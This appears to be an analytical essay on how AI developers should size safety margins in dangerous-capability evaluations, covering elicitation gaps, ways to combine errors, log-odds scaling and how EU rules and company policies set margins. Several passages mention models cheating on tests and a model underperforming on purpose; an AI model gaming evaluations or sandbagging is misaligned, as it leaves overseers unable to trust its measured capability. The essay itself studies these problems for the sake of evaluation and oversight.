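Suppose a developer argues that a new model is no more capable than an accepted one. The new model scores 45, but the test may have underestimated it by up to 12 points, so its true score could be as high as 57. The accepted model scores 50, but the test may have overestimated it by up to 6 points, so its true score could be as low as 44. The new model could therefore be as much as 13 points more capable even though it scored 5 points lower, and the developer has not proved the claim. With these margins, the new model would have to score 32 or less.

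The developer might reply that both models had the same scaffold and token budget, so they share an elicitation gap that cancels in the comparison. The true difference is

*c*(new) − *c*(old) = (45 − 50) + [*g*(new) − *g*(old)] − [*i*(new) − *i*(old)]

The gaps cancel only if they are equal, and identical test conditions don't make them equal, because models differ in how much they gain from extra effort. Suppose the new model scores 5 points below the accepted one. If the new model's gap is 12 points and the accepted model's is 4, the new model is 3 points more capable, even without any inflation. Inflation can also reverse the comparison when the gaps are equal. If both gaps are 12 points but only the accepted model's score is inflated, by 6 points, the new model is 1 point more capable.

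Differences in cheating can reverse a ranking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that at 11.3 hours Sol is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while at over 270 hours it would be far ahead of both. Contamination can mislead in the same way if a developer starts removing test problems from its training data after training the accepted model but before training the new one. Only the accepted model's score would then be inflated, so the new model would look safer than it is.

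To repair the comparison, the developer could rerun both models on unpublished tasks with the known loopholes closed and review the results for cheating. If the scores were still 45 and 50 and the review ruled out an inflated score for the accepted model, the developer would only need evidence that the new model's elicitation gap is at most 5 points larger than the accepted model's.

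## Combining the separate errors into one margin

A laboratory that had retested many past models with the full reference effort could set its margin directly from their total errors, because each total already includes sampling error and the elicitation gap. Few laboratories have such a record, so they usually have to combine a sampling error from a formula, an elicitation gap from a few published comparisons and an estimate of growth between tests from a trend. When deciding whether a model is dangerous, a laboratory should count score inflation as zero unless it has measured some, since the next model may have none.

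### Three ways to add errors

Suppose a test's sampling error is normal, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. Its elicitation gap averages 10 points and has a long tail, with the probability of a gap above *x* points equal to exp(−*x*/10). The separate 95% margins are 8.2 points for sampling and 30.0 points for elicitation.

The most cautious approach is to split the allowed error probability between the sources. The total error can exceed the sum of two margins only if at least one error exceeds its own margin, so

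P(*e*₁ + *e*₂ > *M*₁ + *M*₂) ≤ P(*e*₁ > *M*₁) + P(*e*₂ > *M*₂)

If the laboratory allows 2.5% for each error, the margins are 9.8 and 36.9 points, or 46.7 in total. This total is valid however the two errors are related. Allowing 1% for sampling and 4% for elicitation instead lowers it to 43.8 points. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk in Marginal Problems via Optimal Transport* (2023) credits Makarov with the exact worst case for a sum when the relationship between its parts is unknown. For two errors, that worst case equals the total from the best possible split, so a laboratory that assumes nothing about the relationship can't get a margin noticeably below 43.8 points.

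If the errors are independent, they will rarely both be large, and the laboratory can add them in squares:

*M* = *μ*₁ + *μ*₂ + 1.645 √(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²)

This gives a margin of 10 + 1.645 × 11.2, or 28.4 points. Engineers often use a shorter method, squaring the separate margins, adding the squares and taking the square root. That works only if both errors average zero. If two gaps were always exactly 10 points each, the total would be 20, but the shorter method would give about 14.

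The factor 1.645 is also valid only if the total error is roughly normally distributed. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), an international guide to measurement uncertainty, warns that the method may fail when one error is not normal and contributes most of the spread. Elicitation gaps are likely to be such errors. In the example, true capability exceeds the 28.4-point margin 6.6% of the time instead of 5%. A 99% margin calculated the same way would fail 3.1% of the time instead of 1%.

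The guide's alternative is Monte Carlo simulation. The laboratory chooses a distribution for each error, draws one value from each, adds the values, and repeats this perhaps 100,000 times. It then sorts the totals and takes the value that 95% of them don't exceed, which is 31.2 points here. If the errors are related, the laboratory has to draw their values together from a joint distribution.

| Method | 95% margin (points) | What it assumes |
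|---|---|---|
| Split the 5% evenly | 46.7 | Correct margins for each error |
| Split it 1% and 4% | 43.8 | Correct margins for each error |
| Add in squares | 28.4 | Independent errors with a roughly normal total |
| Simulate the sum | 31.2 | Correct distributions, including how the errors are related |

Simulation is the best choice when there is good evidence for the distributions, but often there isn't. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes a risk model from the organization SaferAI that combines structured surveys of experts, language models acting as simulated experts, and Monte Carlo simulation. For biological risks, estimates of how much AI helps an attacker have to come mainly from the surveys, because there are few past attacks to learn from. Drawing more samples from an expert's guess doesn't make the guess more accurate. When the distributions rest on such guesses,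 I would trust a split more, if only because the laboratory then has to defend two margins instead of two distributions and the relationship between them.

### When adding 95% margins falls short

Adding the two 95% margins without splitting the 5% error probability between them gives 38.2 points in the example, which is more than enough if the errors are independent. For normal errors, adding the margins is always enough, even if the errors are correlated, because a high quantile of their sum can't exceed the sum of their quantiles, as *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) explains.

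Adding the separate margins can give too small a total when an error is usually small but occasionally enormous. *Subadditivity Re–Examined* (Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2005) gives a financial example. An asset's losses are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, except that it has a 0.9% chance of losing an extra 10. Its 99% loss limit is only 3.1, because the chance of the extra loss is just under 1%. With two such independent assets, the chance of at least one extra loss is 1.8%, and the 99% limit for their combined loss is 9.8, compared with 6.2 from adding the separate limits.

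The same thing could happen in a capability test. Suppose refusals and a poor scaffold each hide a few points of ability, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 points, but each also has an independent 4% chance of hiding 30 more. The separate 95% margins are 4.6 points each, which add up to 9.2. The true 95% margin for the sum is 29 points, and the combined error would exceed a 9.2-point margin about 8% of the time. If the laboratory had split the 5% risk evenly between the two errors, each 97.5% margin would have been 29.4 points, which would have made the possible jumps obvious.

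Daníelsson and colleagues conclude that adding quantiles is safe for most financial assets. The exceptions are assets that hardly move and then jump, such as a currency with a fixed exchange rate that the government occasionally devalues. Elicitation gaps look like these exceptions, so adding their quantiles may not be safe. METR found that commercial coding tools made almost no difference to two models, while a change of harness added 37 points to GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

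In an even worse case, the sum of the margins is too small at every probability level, not just at 95% or 99%. *Universal Value-at-Risk superadditivity* (Chen, Lin and Wang, 2026) shows that this requires tails so heavy that the average error is infinite, unless the errors move together perfectly, in which case adding their quantiles is exact. Errors in percentage points can't have an infinite average because scores stop at 100%, but time horizons have no such limit.

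### The log-odds scale

Because scores can't exceed 100%, a margin in percentage points that works at one score may not work at another. A model that scores 90% can't gain 20 points. Going from 79% to 99% is possible but requires eliminating 20 of every 21 failures, which is usually much harder than going from 40% to 60%.

The usual solution is to convert a success rate *p* to log-odds:

*L(p)* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

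The log-odds of a score are zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above it. A 20-point increase adds 0.81 to the log-odds when the score goes from 40% to 60%, but 3.27 when it goes from 79% to 99%. A margin added in log-odds never puts a score outside the range from 0% to 100%. For example, adding 0.81 to the log-odds of a 90% score raises the score to about 95%.

The scale also matters for low scores. On *SWE-Nexus* (2026), a benchmark of software tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 37.8% of tasks in one scaffold and 29.7% in another, a difference of 8.1 points or 0.36 in log-odds. On the hardest tasks, allowing four attempts instead of one raised the average success rate of twelve models from 7.4% to 10.2%. That is only 2.8 points but 0.35 in log-odds, which would raise a middling score by about as much as the better scaffold did.

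The argument for log-odds is that test scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as ability rises, and on such a curve equal steps in ability add equal amounts of log-odds. Pimpale and colleagues used a curve like this to predict later models' benchmark scores from their Elo ratings, with a root-mean-square error of 8.0 points. This is moderate support, since they didn't report how well a straight line would have predicted the scores.

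Log-odds don't make scaffold gaps constant, though. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, lists results on SWE-bench Verified for two scaffolds, a minimal one and one with more tools:

| Model | Minimal scaffold | More tools | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.2% | 10.4 | 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.4% | 7.5 | 0.35 |

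The newer model's gap is 28% smaller in points and 18% smaller in log-odds. So the change of scale accounts for some of the difference, and the rest may be chance or a real difference between the models.

### One case in full

Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks and the danger threshold is 70%. The laboratory used a simple scaffold and thinks the attacker it worries about could build a much better one. It has no measurement of its own for how much a better scaffold would raise the score, so it uses the increase that Pimpale and colleagues reported for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 33% to 62.2%.

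1. In log-odds, 33% is −0.71 and 62.2% is 0.50, so the gap is 1.21.
2. The model's score of 40% is −0.41. Adding 1.21 gives 0.80, which converts back to 69%. This is just under the threshold.
3. With 100 tasks, a score of 40% has a standard error of 4.9 points. The one-sided 95% limit is therefore 40 + 1.645 × 4.9, or 48%.
4. In log-odds, 48% is −0.08. Adding 1.21 gives 1.13, or about 76%. This is over the threshold.

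The laboratory would have cleared the model if it had allowed for the scaffold but not for the small sample of 100 tasks. With both allowances, the model could solve at most 33 of the tasks and still pass.

The 76% is not a 95% bound on the model's capability. The 48% is a 95% limit for chance error, but the 1.21 is a single observed gap, an illustration of how large a gap can be. Even if gaps were exchangeable from model to model, one past gap would have only an even chance of covering the next. The verdict depends almost entirely on this number, which the laboratory took from another model. With the 0.36 from *SWE-Nexus* instead, step 4 would give 57%, and the model would pass easily.

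A real bound requires a distribution of gaps. Suppose, for illustration, that gaps average 0.5 in log-odds and have the same long tail as before. The sampling error in log-odds is about 0.20 (1 divided by the square root of 100 × 0.4 × 0.6). Simulating the sum gives a 95% margin of 1.54 and an upper limit of 76%, which happens to match step 4. If the laboratory won't assume that the errors are independent and splits the 5% evenly between them, the limit rises to 86%, and the model fails in both cases.

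### Growth between tests

These figures describe the model on the day of the test. If the laboratory tests every six months and the clearance also covers models it trains in the meantime, the margin has to include their gains in capability.

Published growth rates differ a great deal. METR put the doubling time of its time horizons at about seven months for 2019 to 2025, and at 89 days for models since 2024, though it later corrected an error that had inflated recent values. AISI's estimate from METR's data is close to four months. Over *m* months with a doubling time of *D* months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/*D*). On METR's curve, with steepness *β*, this adds

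*β* · ln 2 · *m*/*D*

to the log-odds of success on a task of fixed length. If a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, *β* is 0.86. Six months of growth would then have these effects:

| Doubling time | Growth in horizon | Added log-odds | A score of 40% becomes | A limit of 76% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8 times | 0.51 | 53% | 84% |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 0.90 | 62% | 88% |
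| 89 days | about 4 times | 1.22 | 69% | 91% |

At the fastest rate, half a year of growth equals the scaffold gap in the worked case. METR's trend comes mostly from software tasks, so growth on another kind of test could be faster or slower.

If the clearance covers only the version the laboratory tested, none of this growth belongs in the margin, because that model won't improve by itself, though people may still get better at using it. In a draft for SaferAI, Eli and Joel tried to estimate how quickly tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning improve a model after training. They measured each improvement by how many times more training computation would have been needed for the same result. They concluded that the data were too limited for a forecast, and that nobody knew how well different improvements combine.

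The margin for one version should therefore allow for the elicitation methods attackers will plausibly have by the end of the clearance period. A company that hosts the model itself can keep that period short and test again, but the period has no end date if the parameters are public or stolen.

A laboratory that adds allowances for both growth and better elicitation to its margin can count the same progress twice. As models have improved, evaluators have also improved their scaffolds and increased their token budgets, so a trend in the best results already includes some progress in elicitation.

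### When the only verdict is "cannot rule out"

An upper and a lower limit on capability allow three verdicts. The model is below the threshold if the upper limit is at or below it, and above the threshold if the lower limit is above it. Otherwise the laboratory cannot rule out that the model is dangerous.

In the worked case, the lower limit is 32%. The elicitation gap doesn't affect it, since more effort could only raise the score. The upper limit is 76%, so the 70% threshold falls inside the range. The result is "cannot rule out", which is a statistical result like the other two. It would be wrong to report it as showing that the model is dangerous or that it is probably safe. Some companies respond by applying safeguards as a precaution, but that decision depends on tradeoffs that the test doesn't measure.

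A test can be too small to show that any model is below the threshold. Suppose a test has ten tasks and the model fails them all. The 95% upper limit on its success rate is still 26%. After the laboratory adds 1.21 to the log-odds for the scaffold and 0.90 for six months of growth, the limit is 74%, above the threshold of 70%. The laboratory should do this calculation before it runs a test, to check that a model could pass.

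Saturation is a different problem because when a model solves nearly every task, the test gives a lower bound on its ability but no upper bound. If the danger threshold concerns 40-hour attacks and the longest test task takes 12 hours, a score of 97% doesn't show whether the model is above the threshold, and the score alone isn't enough to set a finite margin.

Bova and colleagues illustrate this with invented detection rates on a danger scale from 0 to 10. With a threshold of 5 and tests equally sensitive at every level, their weaker set of tests had just under a 10% chance of never detecting that AI systems had crossed the threshold. That chance rose to 40% when sensitivity dropped sharply above level 6, and to more than 80% when the threshold was also set beyond that drop. In that last case, a second set with much better tests at the lower levels did no better.

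### What makes the margin smaller

Adding more tasks reduces only the sampling error. With 400 tasks instead of 100, a score of 40% would have an upper limit of 44%, and adding the scaffold gap would raise that limit to 72%. The laboratory would need more than 5,000 tasks to get the final figure below 70%.

Harder tasks help when a model is close to saturating the test. On 100 tasks, a score of 97% has a standard error of 0.59 in log-odds, nearly three times the error for a score of 40%. The harder tasks also have to reach the danger threshold, so the laboratory doesn't have to extrapolate from 12-hour tasks to 40-hour ones.

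The allowance for growth is proportional to the interval between tests. With a doubling time of four months, testing every three months instead of six lowers the allowance from 0.90 to 0.45. More frequent testing helps only if the laboratory can finish each round of tests and act on the results before the next model is ready.

In the worked case, stronger elicitation would help most. Suppose the laboratory builds the better scaffold itself and the model then scores 49%, as expected if its gap is 0.36. The 95% upper limit, allowing for chance, is 57%. That leaves a margin of 0.56 in log-odds below the threshold to cover whatever the new scaffold still misses and later growth. At a doubling time of four months, growth alone would use up that margin in less than four months. If the model scores 69% instead, the limit is 77% and the laboratory still can't clear the model, but that result now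 rests on the model's own score rather than on a gap taken from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

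## How company policies and EU rules set margins

A developer that has signed the EU's code of practice must apply a safety margin when it decides whether a model's risks are acceptable. METR and Anthropic wrote allowances for error into their own documents before the code existed. Hardly any of these rules include a number, so each developer mostly decides for itself how wide to make its margin.

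### The EU's margin clause

The European Commission published the code in July 2025. Following it is voluntary, although developers must comply with the AI Act. According to CSET (2025), a policy research center at Georgetown University, EU regulators presume that a developer who follows the code also complies with the Act, which is a strong reason to sign.

The margin comes from Measure 4.1 of the safety chapter, which Future of Life Institute reproduces. For each serious risk, a developer divides capability into measurable tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It then uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a margin that allows for limitations, changes and uncertainties in:

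- the sources of risk, such as capabilities that improve after the assessment
- the assessment itself, such as under-elicitation or the accuracy of similar assessments in the past
- the safeguards, which attackers might get around or switch off

A developer that relies on safeguards needs a margin for how well they work, separate from its margin for the model's capability. It can express the capability margin in points of a test score, but that score doesn't measure how well the safeguards work. Suppose a filter stops 99% of dangerous requests in testing, and attackers then find methods that cut this to 95%. Five times as many dangerous requests get through, although the model is no more capable than before.

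The EU code requires a margin "appropriate for the systemic risk" but doesn't prescribe its size or a method for setting it. The glossary defines "appropriate" broadly enough to include best practice, the state of the art and newer methods. The code mentions the accuracy of past assessments only as an example of what to consider, so a company could ignore its past errors and still argue that it had complied. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin reads the code as requiring developers to quantify the margin. Such a requirement would be an improvement, but the text doesn't contain one, and it lets developers estimate risk in words such as "moderate" or "critical".

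CSET points out that developers also choose how much risk to accept. The size of a margin means little without its threshold. A developer could clear a model that scores 50% with either a 30-point margin below a threshold of 80% or a 5-point margin below a threshold of 55%. CSET says the requirement to define the criteria in advance offers some protection, because a company then can't loosen them just before a release. But the code doesn't explicitly require a developer to fix the size of the margin before it sees the scores.

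### Reports, updates and enforcement

Measure 7.2 requires developers to report to the EU's AI Office the details of their margins and the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would fail. They must also supply the evaluation results, the elicitation methods and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If officials kept these reports, they could check whether a margin would have covered the developer's earlier errors. Outsiders usually can't do this, because developers need to publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. CSET criticizes this as a significant limit on public scrutiny.

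For its most capable models, a developer must update the report at least every six months (Measure 7.6). The developer can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed, if a more capable model will be released within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every risk when compared with an accepted model. If the developer deliberately changes the model in a way that materially raises its capability, it must do a new assessment before release. Between updates, the margin therefore mainly has to cover better ways of using the model, not further training.

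This makes the exception for unchanged models risky, because outsiders can build a better scaffold without the developer changing anything. The drafters partly addressed this by also requiring an update when better evaluation methods undermine the original assessment, but that only helps if the developer notices that this has happened.

The code requires developers to produce information they could use to compile a record of their errors. They must keep descriptions of their evaluations, with results, for at least ten years after release. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. METR leaves blanks for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of that estimate in its example framework for complying with the code, and suggests that the allowance for under-elicitation might draw on "historical precedent".

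The 10th percentile of the forecast arrival date matters most for preparing safeguards, because the harm comes from models that arrive early. If the forecasts are well calibrated, one model in ten should arrive before that date. Four early arrivals in ten independent forecasts would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. Even a short record could therefore expose overconfidence, but the code doesn't require anyone to compare the forecasts with actual arrival dates.

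The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. The experts who led the drafting had asked the AI Office for continuing guidance on how to comply, but it seems no official guidance on calculating the margin has appeared. Developers would learn more from an AI Office decision rejecting a margin as too small than they can from the clause itself.

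### METR's protocol

METR (2024) offered a more definite procedure in an example protocol for testing whether a model could do serious harm by acting on its own. Testers sort tasks into levels by how long they take a human, from 1–4 minutes at level 0 to 64–256 hours at level 6, with each level four times as long as the one before. They average the success rates within each level and add up the averages to get *L*. The capability score, in hours, is

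*H* = 4^*L* / 60

In one of METR's examples, an agent succeeds at 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of tasks on the first five levels and at no tasks on higher levels. Its *L* is 3.34, which gives a score of 1.7 hours.

The tester then adjusts the score for any further training or elicitation that might follow the decision, and compares the adjusted score with a threshold. Because *L* is an exponent, adding to it multiplies the score. METR's work on prompts and tools raised success rates by about 8 percentage points. If the example agent gained 8 points on each of levels 2, 3 and 4, *L* would rise by 0.24 and the score would become 2.4 hours.

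METR cautioned that such gains might be larger on dangerous tasks, because companies have probably spent less effort improving their models at those.

If the 95% confidence interval includes the threshold, the developer must either run all the tasks again or treat the model as above the threshold. A developer that reruns the tasks must correct for stopping early, because otherwise it could keep testing until the model happened to fail enough tasks to bring the interval below the threshold.

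METR also says the computing budget for a task should be at least twice what it would cost to pay a person to do it. At $100 an hour, an eight-hour task would get at least $1,600, far more than AISI's cyber runs cost, though many of AISI's tasks are shorter. To check elicitation, METR asks whether another team could rapidly and predictably improve the result.

The protocol clears a model only if it scores below one hour. For such a model, METR considered it unlikely that even a fourfold increase in scale would create more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. METR called this bound very conservative and didn't propose thresholds for higher scores because it had none it felt able to defend. The bound is now of little use for leading models. METR's newer time-horizon measure isn't directly comparable, but it put Claude Opus 4.6 at several hours even with the public tasks excluded.

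### Anthropic's buffer and its replacement

Anthropic's first scaling policy, from 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. The company committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company still had to show that a model was "sufficiently far below" the next threshold to keep its existing safeguards. If it couldn't, it would act as though the model had crossed that threshold, upgrade the safeguards and check whether the model might have reached the following threshold. For a decision about danger, it is right to put the burden of proof on the claim that a model is below the threshold.

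The policy gave no number for "sufficiently far", but it limited how much could change before the next full assessment. Anthropic would reassess a model after a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of scale that also counts more efficient training methods) or after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation. It measured those improvements in calendar time because it had no better metric. A model could be just short of both limits without needing further testing, so a sound buffer had to cover almost a fourfold increase in effective compute and almost six months of better elicitation together.

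The developer had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances" in widely accessible enhancements. This standard excludes surprising advances, which are what a margin is most needed to cover. The jump in GPT-4 Turbo's hacking score with the Naptime scaffold would presumably have counted as surprising.

For automated AI research, Anthropic used easier tasks as its buffer. It considered a model safely below the research thresholds if the model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A developer can use such a checkpoint without expressing the margin as points on a test. But once a model passes the checkpoint, it no longer provides a buffer, and the developer has to test for the dangerous capability directly.

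In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this system with version 3.0, which it calls a comprehensive rewrite. The July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Anthropic's new policy calls for a strong argument that a model is safe instead of relying on preset safety levels. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and its table of thresholds and mitigations contains no numerical buffer. It acknowledges a drawback, which is that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and would prefer third parties to judge the arguments.

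The table does contain numbers for automated research, but one of them reduces the wrong kind of error. A model can cross this threshold if AI is plausibly making progress twice as fast. Anthropic compares the speed of progress with the rate it would otherwise expect and with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Suppose the expected rate is a ninefold increase in effective scale each year and the fastest past rate was twelvefold. Doubling the expected rate would take an 81-fold increase in a year, while doubling the fastest past rate would take a 144-fold increase. Requiring both makes false alarms rarer but missed alarms more likely. Anthropic can also act on a doubling it expects but hasn't yet seen, which reduces the risk of missed alarms if its forecasts are good.

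### Early warnings

A developer can build in the margin by setting a warning level below the danger threshold. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its danger thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and the company uses early-warning levels to detect when a model is approaching them. Under the decision rule, the warning level is the threshold minus the margin. It has to be low enough to allow for error in the test and any growth in capability before the next test.

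In the earlier example, the test has 100 tasks and the danger threshold is 70%. If the allowances are 0.36 in log-odds for a better scaffold and 0.90 for six months of growth, the score's upper limit after allowing for chance error must stay below about 40%, so the alarm must go off at any score above 32%. A developer that set its alarm at 60% because that looked comfortably below 70% would cover only a fraction of the likely error.

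### Precautionary labels

OpenAI has sometimes given a model a higher rating as a precaution, as in February 2026, when it labeled GPT‑5.3-Codex High for cyber capability. In August it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, and in September it declared that GPT‑6 Astra had reached it.

A developer that labels a model dangerous although its score is below the threshold is applying a safety margin without stating a number. That margin must be larger than the gap between the score and the threshold. When the developer clears a model, the margin must be no larger than that model's gap. Suppose the threshold is 70% and a company labels a model that scores 52% dangerous but clears one that scores 45%. If it applies the same margin to both, that margin is between 18 and 25 points. Outsiders could work this out for real models if companies stated their thresholds on the same scale as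 their test scores.

Astra's later rating supports OpenAI's caution in August, but one case can't show whether the company is cautious enough. If a company restricts every model with more than a 5% chance of being dangerous, about 19 in 20 of the models just above that threshold will turn out to be safe. If further testing found nearly all of those models dangerous, the company's margin would probably be too thin.

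Precautionary labels can also become thresholds for other companies. For biological risk, METR's example framework presumes a model is dangerous if it performs about as well on the relevant benchmarks as models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had labeled dangerous as a precaution. Unless laboratory studies later overturn that presumption, a developer that follows the framework adopts whatever margin those companies used, without knowing how large it was.

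### What the published reports leave out

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares eight developers against the EU's threshold requirements and lists a safety framework for only five. The institute also compared reports on 2025 models and found no mention of elicitation for Llama 4, Grok-4, DeepSeek's R1, GLM-4.6 or Qwen3-Max.

The other three reports describe some of their methods. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking and repeated attempts, and also tested a version that refuses less. OpenAI gave GPT‑5 up to twelve attempts at some cyber tasks, but didn't specify which evaluations used its special training and scaffolds. For research tasks, Google gave Gemini 2.5 Pro about 32 hours, split into either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours.

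These details show that the testers made an effort, but they don't give the size of the remaining gap. To give that size, a report would need the score at several levels of effort, the reference effort for the relevant attacker, and the errors that the company later found in similar tests, and the comparison contains none of these.

Critics also complain, more basically, that companies publish scores without explaining why those scores show a model is safe. In OpenAI's 2025 results, for example, o3 came close to the maximum on one of four biology tests and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still concluded that its models were not yet able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, though they were close, and it didn't say what result would have changed that conclusion. Google published biology results for Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing them with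 human performance. Anthropic stressed that Sonnet 4 was weaker than Opus 4, which doesn't show that Sonnet 4 was below the danger threshold.

Some published scores were also far too low. On a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic's testers obtained 0.21 from Claude 3.6 Sonnet, while METR had obtained 0.51 from the same model. Google first reported about 0.15 on its test of AI research, then recalculated the result to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. An error record would list these as underestimates of 0.30 and 0.57. Critics picked out these cases because the errors were so large, so they don't indicate the typical error, but they show that experienced developers can greatly underestimate a model's capabilities.

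CSET found that the assessments it reviewed almost never defined acceptable levels of risk. One assessment found that fewer than half of the companies reported substantive tests for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism.

Google's recalculation was a direct correction. Anthropic changed its reporting more broadly with version 3, under which it publishes Risk Reports explaining how a model's capabilities, the possible threats and the safeguards fit together. It also aims to have independent outsiders review them. The reports answer the complaint about missing explanations better than another table of scores would. They will be most useful for setting margins if they also disclose errors in earlier reports.

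### A fixed number or expert judgement

Most companies leave room for judgement in deciding whether a model is dangerous. xAI and the coding company Magic are exceptions that rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

The main argument for a fixed numerical margin is that a company can commit to it before it has a finished model to sell. METR wanted its protocol to depend as little as possible on the judgement of a small group, so that outsiders could audit the result. If a company states a 10-point margin and later finds that it underestimated three of its last five models by more than that, everyone can see that the margin is too small. A number that applied to all developers would also stop them from competing by thinning their margins, which is a concern given Anthropic's reason for giving up its unilateral commitments.

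No single margin in points suits every score, and elicitation gaps change between generations of models. Developers also have data on too few past errors for a strong statistical guarantee, so any fixed margin would depend partly on assumptions. Experts can consider evidence that isn't in the record of past errors, such as a new scaffold or signs that a model is underperforming on purpose.

Companies can also get around a fixed margin by changing the threshold it applies to. Between August and November 2025, METR raised the threshold for automated research in its example framework from projects that take experts 8 hours to projects that take them 40. METR also tightened the required security and offered both versions only as illustrations. But if task lengths double every 4.2 months, a fivefold increase in the threshold equals almost ten months of progress, which is more than many margins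 would cover.

Judgement has also led to errors. Even superforecasters, who had no product to release, were badly wrong about how AI would perform at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad. A company's own experts may be better informed, but their employer benefits if they find the model safe. METR warned of a similar problem when a model reaches a threshold. It is often sensible to pause and build better tests, but the developer then has the motive and opportunity to design tests that produce the result it wants.

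A better approach is to fix the procedure for setting the margin instead of its size. Before testing, the developer would publish the threshold, the reference effort, the quantile it wants to cover and the way it will calculate the margin. Experts could widen the margin whenever they saw a reason to, but could narrow it only with a new measurement on the model itself, such as a test with the better scaffold that the margin was meant to allow for. This treats the two errors differently because their consequences differ, and it still lets experts use what they know.

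Regulators could set the quantile and leave the rest of the calculation to developers. The EU might be able to do this without rewriting its code, because signatories have already agreed to interpret the safety chapter in line with the AI Office's guidance.
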